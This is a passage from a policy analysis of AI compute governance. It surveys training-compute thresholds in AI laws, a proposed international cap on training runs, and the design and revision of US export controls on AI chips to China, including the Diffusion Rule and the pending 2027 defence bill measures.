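Lawmakers have mostly taken up one part of this argument, that training compute is easy to measure. Several laws use training compute to identify which models need extra attention.

| Law | Threshold (operations) | Main duties above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 | Tell the government about training plans, security and safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
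| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, secure the model | Duties in force since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | Publish information about each model, report serious incidents; large companies also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | 10^26 | Similar to California's; large companies must also register | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

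By the estimates given earlier, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is above the European threshold but below the American ones, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is above all of them.

President Biden's order, published in the Federal Register (2023), went further than the later laws because it also covered hardware. The owner of any cluster with a theoretical capacity above 10^20 operations a second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s, had to report its location and size. At a realistic speed, such a cluster would take about a month to train a model using 10^26 operations. The order also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained very large models. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was only 10^23 operations, because a specialised model can be dangerous with far less compute.

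President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). His own order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has no compute threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers, based on classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and the order rules out using this scheme to create a licensing requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a voluntary scheme leaves a gap if a major developer declines to take part. Outside the scheme, the administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with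 advanced hacking abilities.

EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk", but its developer can argue otherwise, and the Commission can also classify models below that threshold as posing one. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will.

Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, developers must count the compute they use to refine a model or to generate artificial training data for it. A company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The guidelines also set a much lower figure, 10^23 operations, as a sign that a model is general-purpose, provided it can generate language, images or video. Developers of general-purpose models have lighter duties, such as providing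 technical documentation and a copyright policy. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to fine developers in August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

In the United States, regulation of this kind has moved to the states. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that all cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California and New York combine the compute threshold with a revenue threshold, so only developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the full set of duties. A developer normally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York.

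New York's law is aimed at catastrophic risks, which it defines to include the death or serious injury of more than fifty people or over $1 billion in property damage from a single incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Incident reports filed under the law are exempt from the state's public records law. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the state opened its registration website on 10 November 2026 and that developers face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A week later, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The Illinois law also starts in 2027.

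The training-compute thresholds in the EU, California and New York determine which developers have duties, but they don't affect who can buy or rent chips. Regulators depend largely on each developer to report its own training compute honestly. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required operators of large clusters to identify customers who rented enough compute to train a powerful model, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. The case for controlling hardware has therefore influenced AI safety law much less than the case for measuring training compute.

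### The threshold as a first filter

An obvious objection to these laws is that the amount of compute doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. Heim and Koessler (2024) agree in *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute is only a crude indicator of risk. Scaling laws connect compute to performance on the training task, but the links from performance to useful abilities and from abilities to risk are less regular. Risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

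They respond that a threshold should only pick out the models that deserve a closer look. A developer whose model crosses it should have to notify the regulator and test the model, and the test results should then determine most of the safety measures. Other laws work this way. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their risks, even though some of these platforms may turn out to be harmless.

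Compute is a suitable basis for a regulatory threshold because a developer can estimate it before training starts. Tests of a model's abilities are more informative, but they cannot be run until the model exists. A cloud company can also check the compute figure without seeing the developer's data or methods. Compute is expensive enough that small companies fall below the threshold. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the computing for a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, on optimistic assumptions about rental prices.

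Choosing the compute threshold remains difficult. Regulators have reason to lower it as algorithms improve, but also to raise it as cheaper computing brings smaller companies above it, or if experience shows that models just above it are harmless. Heim and Koessler recommend updating the threshold regularly and, if compute becomes a worse guide to risk, adding other metrics such as the number of users.

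Some of their advice is out of date. They wanted regulators to count only the compute used in the main phase of training, because later refinement usually added about 1% to the total and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of. Developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning, a form of refinement that rewards a model for good answers. The European and Californian laws count refinement too, which now looks like the better choice.

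The first-filter argument is convincing as long as the duties are light, but a measure as crude as computing power is much harder to defend as the basis for a ban. With light duties, if the threshold wrongly includes a harmless model, its developer has to do some paperwork and testing. If the threshold misses a dangerous specialised model, other laws have to deal with it.

### An international cap on training

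Some researchers do want a ban. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments could still halt the development of more powerful AI if they later decided it was too dangerous. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers human extinction a serious risk of advanced AI. The paper describes an international agreement whose central measure is a cap on training compute.

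Countries that joined would prohibit any training run above the cap. They would move all clusters above a certain size into monitored data centres and track chip production so that new chips went only to those sites. They would use monitoring equipment to check that nobody was using the chips for banned training. They would also restrict some AI research, including work on more efficient general-purpose training and on ways to spread a training run across many small sites. Each country would let the others verify all this, because none would keep to the limits for long if it suspected its rivals of breaking them. People could keep using existing AI models.

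The agreement targets training because Barnett thinks it is far easier to restrict than inference. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips are enough to run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which would fit in the memory of two standard eight-H100 servers. To stop people from running a dangerous model, a government would have to monitor clusters that small all over the world.

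Deleting the model wouldn't solve the problem either. Developers routinely save many copies during training, and nobody has a reliable way to prove to another country that every copy is gone. Barnett therefore argues that governments have to act before anyone trains a dangerous model. The same applies to a model that could automate AI research, even if it isn't directly dangerous, because it might discover better training methods without another large training run.

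The difference in the number of chips matters more for some dangers than for others. One copy of a model might be enough to help design a weapon, but automating a large research programme would probably take thousands of copies, which would need a large cluster that inspectors could find. Some models also give better answers when given more computing time per question. Barnett notes that if a model becomes dangerous only with a lot of this computing time, monitoring data centres would still cover it.

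Barnett lists fifteen ways governments could lose the option of a halt and judges how reversible each is. Five are almost impossible to reverse: continued progress in algorithms, a new and much more efficient approach to AI, and the development, public release and independent spread of a dangerous model. Six would be difficult to reverse, including the spread of chips to places where nobody tracks them, the growth of new chip supply chains, and society's dependence on AI. The other four are reversible, and three of them are political: the influence of AI companies, countries' refusal to accept inspections, and a lack of credible penalties for cheating.

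Much depends on how fast algorithms improve, and estimates vary widely. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^26 operations to train today. After three years at the slow rate, a single H100 would still need about 300 years to train an equivalent model. At the fast rate, it would need about two weeks, ignoring its memory limits. The agreement's restrictions on research are meant to prevent the second outcome, but they are among its hardest parts to enforce because inspectors would have to monitor what scientists work on. Barnett suggests regular interviews with the relatively small number of researchers who can advance the most capable models.

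The paper gives no figure for the cap, so it is hard to judge how restrictive it would be. A cap above the largest existing training runs would not affect current development for a while, but a much lower one would stop ordinary commercial projects. The limit on unmonitored clusters would probably have to fall as algorithms improved, and it would then cover the small-scale computing that Heim, Anderljung and Belfield want to exempt.

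Politics is an even bigger obstacle. Barnett accepts that world leaders are unlikely to agree to such inspections today, but points out that the United States and the Soviet Union allowed intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. Those treaties limited weapons that both sides already had and feared. An AI agreement would require governments to give up a technology they expect to make them richer and stronger, because of a danger many officials doubt. A serious AI disaster might change officials' minds, but by then someone might already have trained the model the agreement was meant to prevent.

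For now, Barnett recommends more modest steps that would keep the option open. Governments would locate existing chips, require new ones to report their location, and fund research into how to tell training from inference. They would also keep chipmaking equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspections, and encourage small customers to rent chips in large data centres instead of buying their own. These measures could have some value even to a government that doesn't support a halt, since it would need much of the same information to enforce export controls or milder safety rules. But they would have a commercial cost, because they would limit who can own or make AI chips.

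## The security case for keeping chips from China

An international cap on training is only a proposal, but the United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022. The officials who wrote these restrictions wanted to keep the most capable AI away from China's armed forces and intelligence services, a narrower aim than regulating AI everywhere. They chose chips because China couldn't make enough good ones itself.

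### AI as a source of military power

Much of the argument comes from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, set up by Congress in 2018 and chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. In its *Final Report* (2021), the commission predicted that armed forces would use AI to find targets faster, coordinate drones, attack computer networks and sort through more intelligence than analysts could read. The commissioners thought the United States was unprepared, and that China could overtake it in AI within a decade.

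The commission wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking. It recommended subsidies for American factories and asked the American, Dutch and Japanese governments to deny China the most advanced lithography machines. Its proposals for AI chips themselves were milder. It mainly wanted sellers to report their sales and the government to block sales that would support human rights abuses.

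The government later gave a similar justification for restricting the chips. When it revised the controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) wrote that advanced AI models could improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems. Hacking has since become the clearest example of the danger, and the hacking tests in the Trump administration's June 2026 order suggest that American officials think a commercial model can be dangerous if the wrong people get it.

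For years the United States tried a less drastic policy, selling chips to Chinese companies but not to the military, with poor results. *Silicon Twist* (2022), a CSET study by Fedasiuk, Elmgren and Lu, identified 97 AI chips in the Chinese military's public purchase records, nearly all of them American designs. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2023 that China's main nuclear weapons laboratory had bought American chips at least a dozen times in two and a half years, although it had been on a US blacklist since 1997. Intermediaries can buy chips and pass them on, and China's policy of "military-civil fusion" encourages companies to share technology with the armed forces. Supporters of denial conclude that the United States can't supply Chinese companies without also supplying the military.

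These cases show that Chinese military buyers wanted American chips and could get them in small numbers. A ban on large sales might not stop small purchases, which are the easiest to smuggle. Many military uses of AI need little computing power. A drone that recognises vehicles, for instance, can run its model on a cheap chip that no export control covers. The military case for denying China chips is therefore strongest for work that needs a frontier model or many copies of one, such as large-scale hacking, intelligence analysis and weapons research.

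### Chips as China's weak point

China has plenty of AI researchers, data and electricity. Its shortage is in advanced chips, because it has no EUV machines and little experience of making high-bandwidth memory. Gregory Allen, who had worked on AI policy at the Pentagon before joining CSIS, explained how the October 2022 controls exploited this shortage in *Choking Off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022). He identified four chokepoints:

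- AI chips that China could buy
- the software it would need to design its own
- the machines it would need to manufacture them
- the components it would need to build such machines

Each restriction blocks a way around the one before it. If the United States banned only the chips, Chinese companies could design replacements and have them made at home. Allen described the policy as an attempt to strangle large parts of China's technology industry "with an intent to kill". He noted that earlier controls had aimed only to slow China's progress, and mostly its military progress.

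Epoch AI estimates that the United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022. FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of a Washington think tank that favours tough policies on China, quotes Lin Junyang, one of Alibaba's AI leaders, who told a conference in Beijing that the American advantage might be "one to two orders of magnitude", or ten to a hundred times. Lin's remark makes it hard to dismiss the gap as American propaganda, although Chinese developers have a reason to complain about their shortage of chips, since their government can help them.

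FDD Action also argues that AI chips are scarce, so each one that goes to China leaves an American customer waiting.

### What a lead is worth

Until 2022, American governments tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of their rivals, and let them buy better technology as the frontier moved. That September, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in a speech that this was no longer enough for technologies as fundamental as advanced chips, in which the United States had to maintain "as large of a lead as possible". BIS published its controls three weeks later.

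Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a reason to value a large lead in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released models that came close to American ones at a much lower cost, and many people took this as proof that the controls had failed. Amodei replied that costs were falling quickly for everyone and that developers would spend the savings on more capable models. He expected that AI better than almost all people at almost everything would arrive in 2026 or 2027, or soon after, and would need millions of chips. He thought China might smuggle tens of thousands of chips but doubted it could smuggle millions.

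Amodei thought that if China got millions of chips, both countries would have advanced AI systems, and China might put more of its effort into military uses. If China didn't get the chips, the United States and its allies would have these systems first. They could then use AI to develop better AI, which might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

A rough calculation shows how much time a lead in compute might provide. Suppose that China has a seventh as much compute as the United States, that both countries put the same share into their largest training run, and that both totals grow 4.3-fold a year, the rate at which the training compute of notable models has grown. China would then reach any given size of run about 16 months after the United States. With a tenfold gap, the delay would be about 19 months, and with a hundredfold gap, just over three years. China could shorten the delay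 by concentrating its chips on one project or by learning from American models and research.

Computing power also matters after training, because a Chinese developer that matched or stole an American model would still need chips to run it. With a seventh of the chips, it could run a seventh as many copies to look for software flaws or do research. This argument for denying China chips therefore holds even if the best models don't stay secret.

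Extra time could also make AI safer. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei suggested that democracies with a clear lead could use part of it to learn how their models work before building more powerful ones. American developers would have to slow down to do this, and they also compete with each other. Even with a 16-month lead over China, OpenAI would have little freedom to pause if Anthropic or Google were only a few months behind, unless the government made all of them pause.

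Amodei's company competes with DeepSeek, so he has a commercial interest in the controls, but his reasoning can be judged separately. Its weakest assumption is that the next few years will decide who leads in AI. If that is right, denying China chips during those years could matter enormously, even if China later builds its own chip industry. If AI develops more slowly, China will have time to replace the missing chips, and American companies will have lost a large market for a temporary advantage.

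### How US export controls work

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes the Commerce Department to control exports of goods that have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through a set of regulations with four main parts.

The Commerce Control List describes products by their technical features and gives each type a code. Advanced AI chips have the code 3A090, and computers that contain them have the code 4A090. The code and the destination determine whether the seller needs a licence. A seller must therefore know a chip's exact specifications, and a designer can try to create a chip that falls just outside the description.

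The Entity List names companies and other organisations that need a licence even for products that others in their country can buy freely. BIS added the Chinese technology company Huawei in 2019 and the chipmaker SMIC in 2020. The list is less useful against newly registered companies than against known buyers.

The foreign direct product rule extends American law to goods made abroad. TSMC makes its chips in Taiwan, but it uses American machines and design software. If a chip is the direct product of such technology and meets the other conditions of the rule, TSMC needs an American licence to sell it to a controlled buyer. BIS used this power against Huawei in 2020, and TSMC stopped supplying the company that September. Foreign factories can't easily ignore the rule, because they depend on American suppliers for spare parts and new machines. Companies that break the rule also risk heavy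 fines. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling drives to Huawei.

The last part is licence review. BIS examines each application with the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, under a policy that depends on the product and destination. A "presumption of denial" means the agencies will refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason not to. Under "case-by-case" review, they start without that presumption. A government can therefore tighten or loosen the controls considerably without changing the technical limits.

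### The rules of 2022 to 2025, and the chips made to fit them

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for export to China if its total processing performance, or TPP, was at least 4,800 and its links to other chips could carry at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100, its leading chip since 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second.

312 × 16 = 4,992

The A100 was just above the first limit and exactly at the second, since its links ran at 600 gigabytes per second. The newer H100 was far above both. BIS included link speed because a chip with slow links is less useful in a large training cluster.

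The rule restricted only chips that exceeded both limits, so Nvidia needed to change only one feature. It cut the A100's links to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the result in China as the A800. It then cut the H100's links from 900 to 400 and called that version the H800. The H800 could do over three times as much arithmetic as the A100, which Nvidia could no longer sell in China. Good engineers could partly overcome the slower links. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s after writing software that reduced the time the chips spent waiting for each other. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2023 that Chinese internet companies had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, mostly A800s.

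The October 2022 rule also restricted exports of American chipmaking machines to Chinese factories that made processors at 14 or 16 nanometres or below, DRAM at 18 nanometres or below, or flash memory with at least 128 layers. Americans needed a licence to help such factories, even when the equipment was foreign.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the rule into effect quickly, and companies complained. BIS received 43 public comments. One commenter said only a small group of experts could understand the rule, and others wanted more notice. BIS replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile machines and parts.

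#### October 2023: performance density

A year later BIS dropped the limit on link speed and required a licence for any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, including the A800 and the H800. It also added a second measure to stop sellers from dividing a powerful chip into small ones.

performance density = TPP ÷ area of the processor in square millimetres

The H100's processor has an area of 814 square millimetres and a TPP of 15,824, so its performance density is 19.4. If Nvidia cut the design into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,956, but the density would still be 19.4. The new rule covered any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92, so all four would need a licence. Nvidia would have to cut the H100 into ten pieces to get below 1,600, and a buyer would then have to connect ten times as many chips.

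A lower tier covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Sellers could export some of these chips after notifying BIS, which could object.

Nvidia responded with the H20, which kept the H100's large processor but disabled or slowed much of its arithmetic, limiting it to 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second.

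148 × 16 = 2,368, and 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9

The H20 is 1.3% below the TPP limit of 2,400, and its density is below the limit of 3.2 for slower chips. Since BIS no longer limited link speed, Nvidia restored the links to 900 gigabytes per second. The rule did not limit memory speed either, so Nvidia could give the H20 its fast memory.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Links (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) | Why Nvidia could sell it to China |
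|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | about 2,000 | Not allowed without a licence after October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | about 2,000 | Links below 600; allowed until the 2023 rule |
| H100 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 | Not allowed without a licence after October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 | Links below 600; allowed until the 2023 rule |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 | TPP below 2,400 and density below 3.2; allowed until April 2025 |

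The H20 was much worse than the H800 for training but often better for inference. BIS closed this gap in April 2025 with a letter telling Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence because of its memory and link speeds. The government soon changed its mind about H20 sales, as part of a wider move towards selling chips to China.

The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries, to make it harder to send chips to China through them, and to companies anywhere whose headquarters or parent company is in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security would presume denial of licence applications for China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and approval for most other buyers.

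#### December 2024 and January 2025: memory and foundries

By late 2024, Huawei's Ascend chips were the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's, and they depended on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In December 2024 BIS restricted HBM with a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of the memory stack. Every type of HBM then in production exceeded that limit, and HBM3E reaches roughly ten. The foreign direct product rule extended the restriction to South Korean memory. BIS exempted HBM already packaged with a processor, so the restriction didn't affect Nvidia's H20.

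The same package restricted 24 more types of chipmaking machine and three types of software, and added 140 organisations to the Entity List. Many of these organisations were Chinese toolmakers, which Allen had identified two years earlier as the last of the four chokepoints.

The foundry rule of January 2025 followed the discovery that Huawei's AI chips contained processors TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese design company. TSMC could not legally supply Huawei with them, but a foundry sees only a design and the customer's account of what it is for.

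BIS responded by reversing the burden of proof. A foundry must now presume that any processor made at 14 or 16 nanometres or below is a restricted AI chip. It can overcome the presumption if BIS trusts the chip's designer, or if a trusted company packages the chip and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The foundry or packager estimates this number by multiplying the chip's area by its transistor density. At 90 million transistors per square millimetre, roughly the density of a 7nm process, a chip of about 330 square millimetres would reach the limit. Most phone processors are well below it, while the H100 has 80 billion transistors. In the same month, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Trump administration abandoned before it took effect.

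The rules put Sullivan's new aim into practice by keeping the main limit at 4,800 while chips improved. The A100 was 4% above the limit. The H100 is more than three times the limit, and Nvidia's B200, from the next generation, Blackwell, is about seven and a half times the limit, at about 36,000. As long as the government enforces a fixed limit, the gap between what American and Chinese customers can buy from Nvidia widens with each generation. The government can also narrow the gap at any time by granting licences. In December 2025, the Trump administration decided to allow sales of the H200, which has the H100's processor and better memory. Supporters of denial have since asked Congress to remove some of the government's discretion over licences.

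### The defence bill for 2027

The U.S. Congress passes a bill every year to authorise military programmes, and members attach unrelated measures to it because it nearly always becomes law. The House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is more than 4,000 pages long and includes three measures on chips: the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act.

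The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress a role in export licences. FDD Action explained in January that the House version from the winter would require the Commerce Department to send Congress each proposed licence for an advanced AI chip 30 days in advance. Congress could then block the licence with a joint resolution, under a process modelled on the one for arms sales. The president could veto the resolution, which limits Congress's power. In 2019 President Trump vetoed three resolutions against arms sales, and Congress failed to override him.

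The U.S. Senate's version of the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), introduced in April by three Republicans and three Democrats, relied more on conditions that officials would have to meet. It divided data-centre chips into two groups. "Covered" chips would need an individual licence and 30 days' notice to Congress. "Restricted" chips couldn't go to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Russia at all.

The bill would cover a chip if its TPP was 4,800 or more, or if it passed one of the lower limits from 2023. It would also cover chips with a memory speed of 1,400 gigabytes per second or more, which would include the H20. The restricted group would consist of chips with a TPP of at least 21,000, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 21. The H100 and H200 are below the 21,000 TPP and density limits, while the B200 is above that TPP limit, so the bill would ban Blackwell chips but still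 allow licenses for the older ones.

The bill also addressed chips designed to fit the rules. For any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026, the restricted group would start at a TPP of 4,800, or lower for dense chips. Nvidia therefore couldn't reduce a new processor's TPP to just under 21,000 and ask for a licence. It could still design another chip with the H20's TPP of 2,368, but would need a licence if the chip had fast memory.

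For each licence, the Commerce Department would have to certify that the buyer doesn't and won't support China's military, intelligence or surveillance services, and that American customers won't face shortages of chips or memory. It would also have to certify that the sale won't harm the American lead in total installed computing power. If officials read this condition strictly, it would rule out almost every sale, since any chip sent to China narrows the lead a little.

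The April bill would also cancel existing licences and block new ones until two weeks after the government gave Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. It sets no deadline for the strategy, so the freeze could last indefinitely. The strategy would have to address whether China would reduce its efforts to make its own AI chips if it could buy American ones, which is a central question in the dispute.

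The version of the ban in the defence bill would prohibit exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, according to Chris McGuire, a former White House official cited in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). An 18-month ban fits Amodei's view that the next few years are decisive, but it would do little for Sullivan's aim of keeping the largest possible lead unless Congress renewed the ban.

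The MATCH Act, as Senator Ricketts's office (2026) described it in April, would cut off every factory run by five Chinese companies, including SMIC, Huawei and the memory maker CXMT, from foreign chipmaking machines, servicing and technical support. The ban on servicing could have a faster effect than the ban on sales, because factories need a steady supply of parts and expert repairs to keep their existing machines running. Allied governments would have 150 days to show progress towards matching American controls. If they didn't, the United States would apply the foreign direct product rule to their companies. Congress has since softened the measure, according to McGuire, but it would still ban the use of American technology in several advanced tools that companies can now sell to China.

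The Chip Security Act would require companies to track their chips so they can detect smuggling. The defence bill would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. That would close a significant gap, because a Chinese company that can't import a chip may still be able to rent one in another country.

Supporters of these measures have failed before. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, persuaded Congress to drop the GAIN AI Act from that year's defence bill. The act would have given American buyers priority for chips. The new measures had strong support from both parties by July 2026, when *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported that all three would go into the Senate's defence bill. They gained further momentum in early December, after senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the possible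 diversion of chips to China through Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore that denies wrongdoing.

As of 9 December 2026, the chip measures were not yet law. The House had published its final text the day before and could vote that week. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that Congress was on course to pass the measures within days. The Senate would have to approve the same text before the bill went to President Trump.

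## The market case for selling chips widely

While Congress works on tighter controls, the American chip industry has argued for looser ones, and for much of 2025 and 2026 the White House agreed. The industry argues that the United States gains more from having the world run AI on American chips than from keeping those chips away from a rival. Supporters apply this argument both to China and to countries such as India and the United Arab Emirates, which could buy from American or Chinese suppliers.

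### Customers as a source of influence

Nvidia's Jensen Huang told investors in May 2025 that China already had AI and that the question was whether it would run on American technology. He said about half of the world's AI researchers are in China. Those who learn on Nvidia's chips write for CUDA, the company's programming software, and much of the code they publish then works best on Nvidia's chips in other countries too. If they write for Huawei's chips instead, a company in Indonesia may find that a good Chinese model runs best on Huawei's hardware.

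David Sacks, an investor who was President Trump's adviser on AI, turned this into a policy. In 2025 he argued that the United States would win the AI race if most of the world used its chips, cloud services and models, and that countries denied American chips would turn to China as soon as Huawei had enough to sell. That July he defended sales of the H20, Nvidia's weakened chip for China, as a way to stop Huawei from having the Chinese market to itself and using it to become a global competitor.

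Sacks's argument fits the economics of chipmaking, because a guaranteed home market would help pay for the production experience foundries need to lower their defect rates. But Huawei's main difficulty has been making enough chips to sell, so keeping Nvidia out would probably bring it little immediate benefit. Over several years, high prices and guaranteed demand could still attract investment that Huawei would otherwise struggle to get.

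A supplier can influence a dependent customer by threatening to stop selling, but the threat also encourages the customer to look elsewhere. Huawei has put great effort into building a Chinese supply chain since American controls cut it off from TSMC. Habits and software give the United States influence without a threat, but this influence is weakest over the largest AI companies, which can afford to rewrite their software. Google, for instance, trains its leading models on its own chips without CUDA.

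The industry's other argument is that foreign revenue pays for the next generation of chips. In the financial year to January 2025, Nvidia earned $17.1 billion in China, 13% of its revenue, and spent $12.9 billion on research and development. However, it made an operating profit of $81 billion after paying for that research, so it could have done the same work without China. As long as TSMC is short of capacity, Nvidia can usually sell the chips that don't go to China to someone else. The argument would be stronger if spending on AI fell and Nvidia had chips it couldn't sell.

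### The AI Diffusion Rule

The industry had a better case against a rule that the Biden administration issued a week before it left office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions for trusted buyers and small orders. BIS reasoned that every export, even to an ally, adds some risk of theft or diversion, and that Chinese companies had already used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips. But it accepted that foreign companies needed large numbers of chips to benefit economically from AI. Its compromise was to keep the largest clusters in low-risk countries and let other countries buy limited amounts.

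| Group | Destinations | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 18 close partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan | Almost unrestricted for companies based in these countries |
| Tier 2 | Most of the world, including India, Poland and the United Arab Emirates | A cap for each country of 790 million TPP up to the end of 2027 |
| Tier 3 | China, Russia and others under a US arms embargo | Existing restrictions continued |

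The cap for a Tier 2 country equals some 50,000 H100s, at about 15,800 TPP each. That is about three times as many as Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. A single buyer could also receive 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence.

Companies and governments could get larger exceptions by meeting security conditions. American cloud companies that met the U.S. government's standards could build in Tier 2 countries without their chips counting toward the caps, but they had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7% in any one Tier 2 country. An approved company from a Tier 2 country could buy the equivalent of up to 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027. A government that signed a security agreement with Washington could double its country's cap.

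The rule also introduced the first export control on model weights, because a buyer who couldn't get the chips might otherwise get the finished model. BIS applied the control to models trained with at least 10^26 operations but exempted published weights, which anyone can download.

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents almost all of the American chip industry by revenue, sent its objections in April, a month before the deadline, to give the new administration time to act. It complained that officials had written the rule without formally consulting the industry. Under the rule, India and Luxembourg had the same cap. One large cloud company could use up a country's whole allowance. This would encourage companies to apply early and ask for more than they needed, partly to keep competitors out.

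Some of the association's complaints were about how the caps counted computing power. When a foundry sent wafers to a packaging company in another country, the chips' computing power could count towards the caps more than once. A country with a big packaging industry could therefore reach its limit without running much AI. The limits would also become outdated quickly, because some companies' chips had nearly quadrupled in TPP within two years. For example, a cap that allowed a country to buy 50,000 H100s would allow only 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s.

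Partner governments objected to being in the middle tier, Tier 2. It included 17 of the European Union's 27 members, even though goods move freely within the EU. The European Commission responded that selling chips to EU members was an economic opportunity for the United States and no risk to U.S. security. The Semiconductor Industry Association pointed to Poland and Czechia and said more than twenty NATO allies were in Tier 2. The rule's list shows 19, still more than half of the alliance.

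The industry also warned that the caps would drive these countries to Chinese suppliers. That was a less immediate danger, since China had few AI chips to export in 2025 and 50,000 H100s was more than most countries wanted. The diplomatic damage was more certain, because Washington was showing dozens of friendly governments that it didn't fully trust them at a time when it wanted their help in controlling China's access to chips.

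On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration dropped the rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the agency not to enforce it, according to the law firm Reed Smith. BIS said the rule would have stifled innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status", the research company Kharon reported. At the same time, BIS warned companies about using Huawei's AI chips, so the administration was also trying to limit Huawei's market directly.

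Formally removing the Diffusion Rule took another eighteen months. BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, decided in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the announcement's instruction not to enforce the Diffusion Rule was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That act requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress. According to the law firm Pillsbury, BIS hadn't submitted the instruction, and the Diffusion Rule was still part of the federal regulations.

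BIS finally removed most of it on 19 November 2026, including the control on model weights. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS kept an exception for chipmakers and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips. The interim final rule also added restrictions, including one on renting chips to Chinese companies. Most exports of AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence because of the risk of diversion, although qualifying American companies there are exempt. The administration had rejected worldwide licensing, but diversion led it back to licensing by country.

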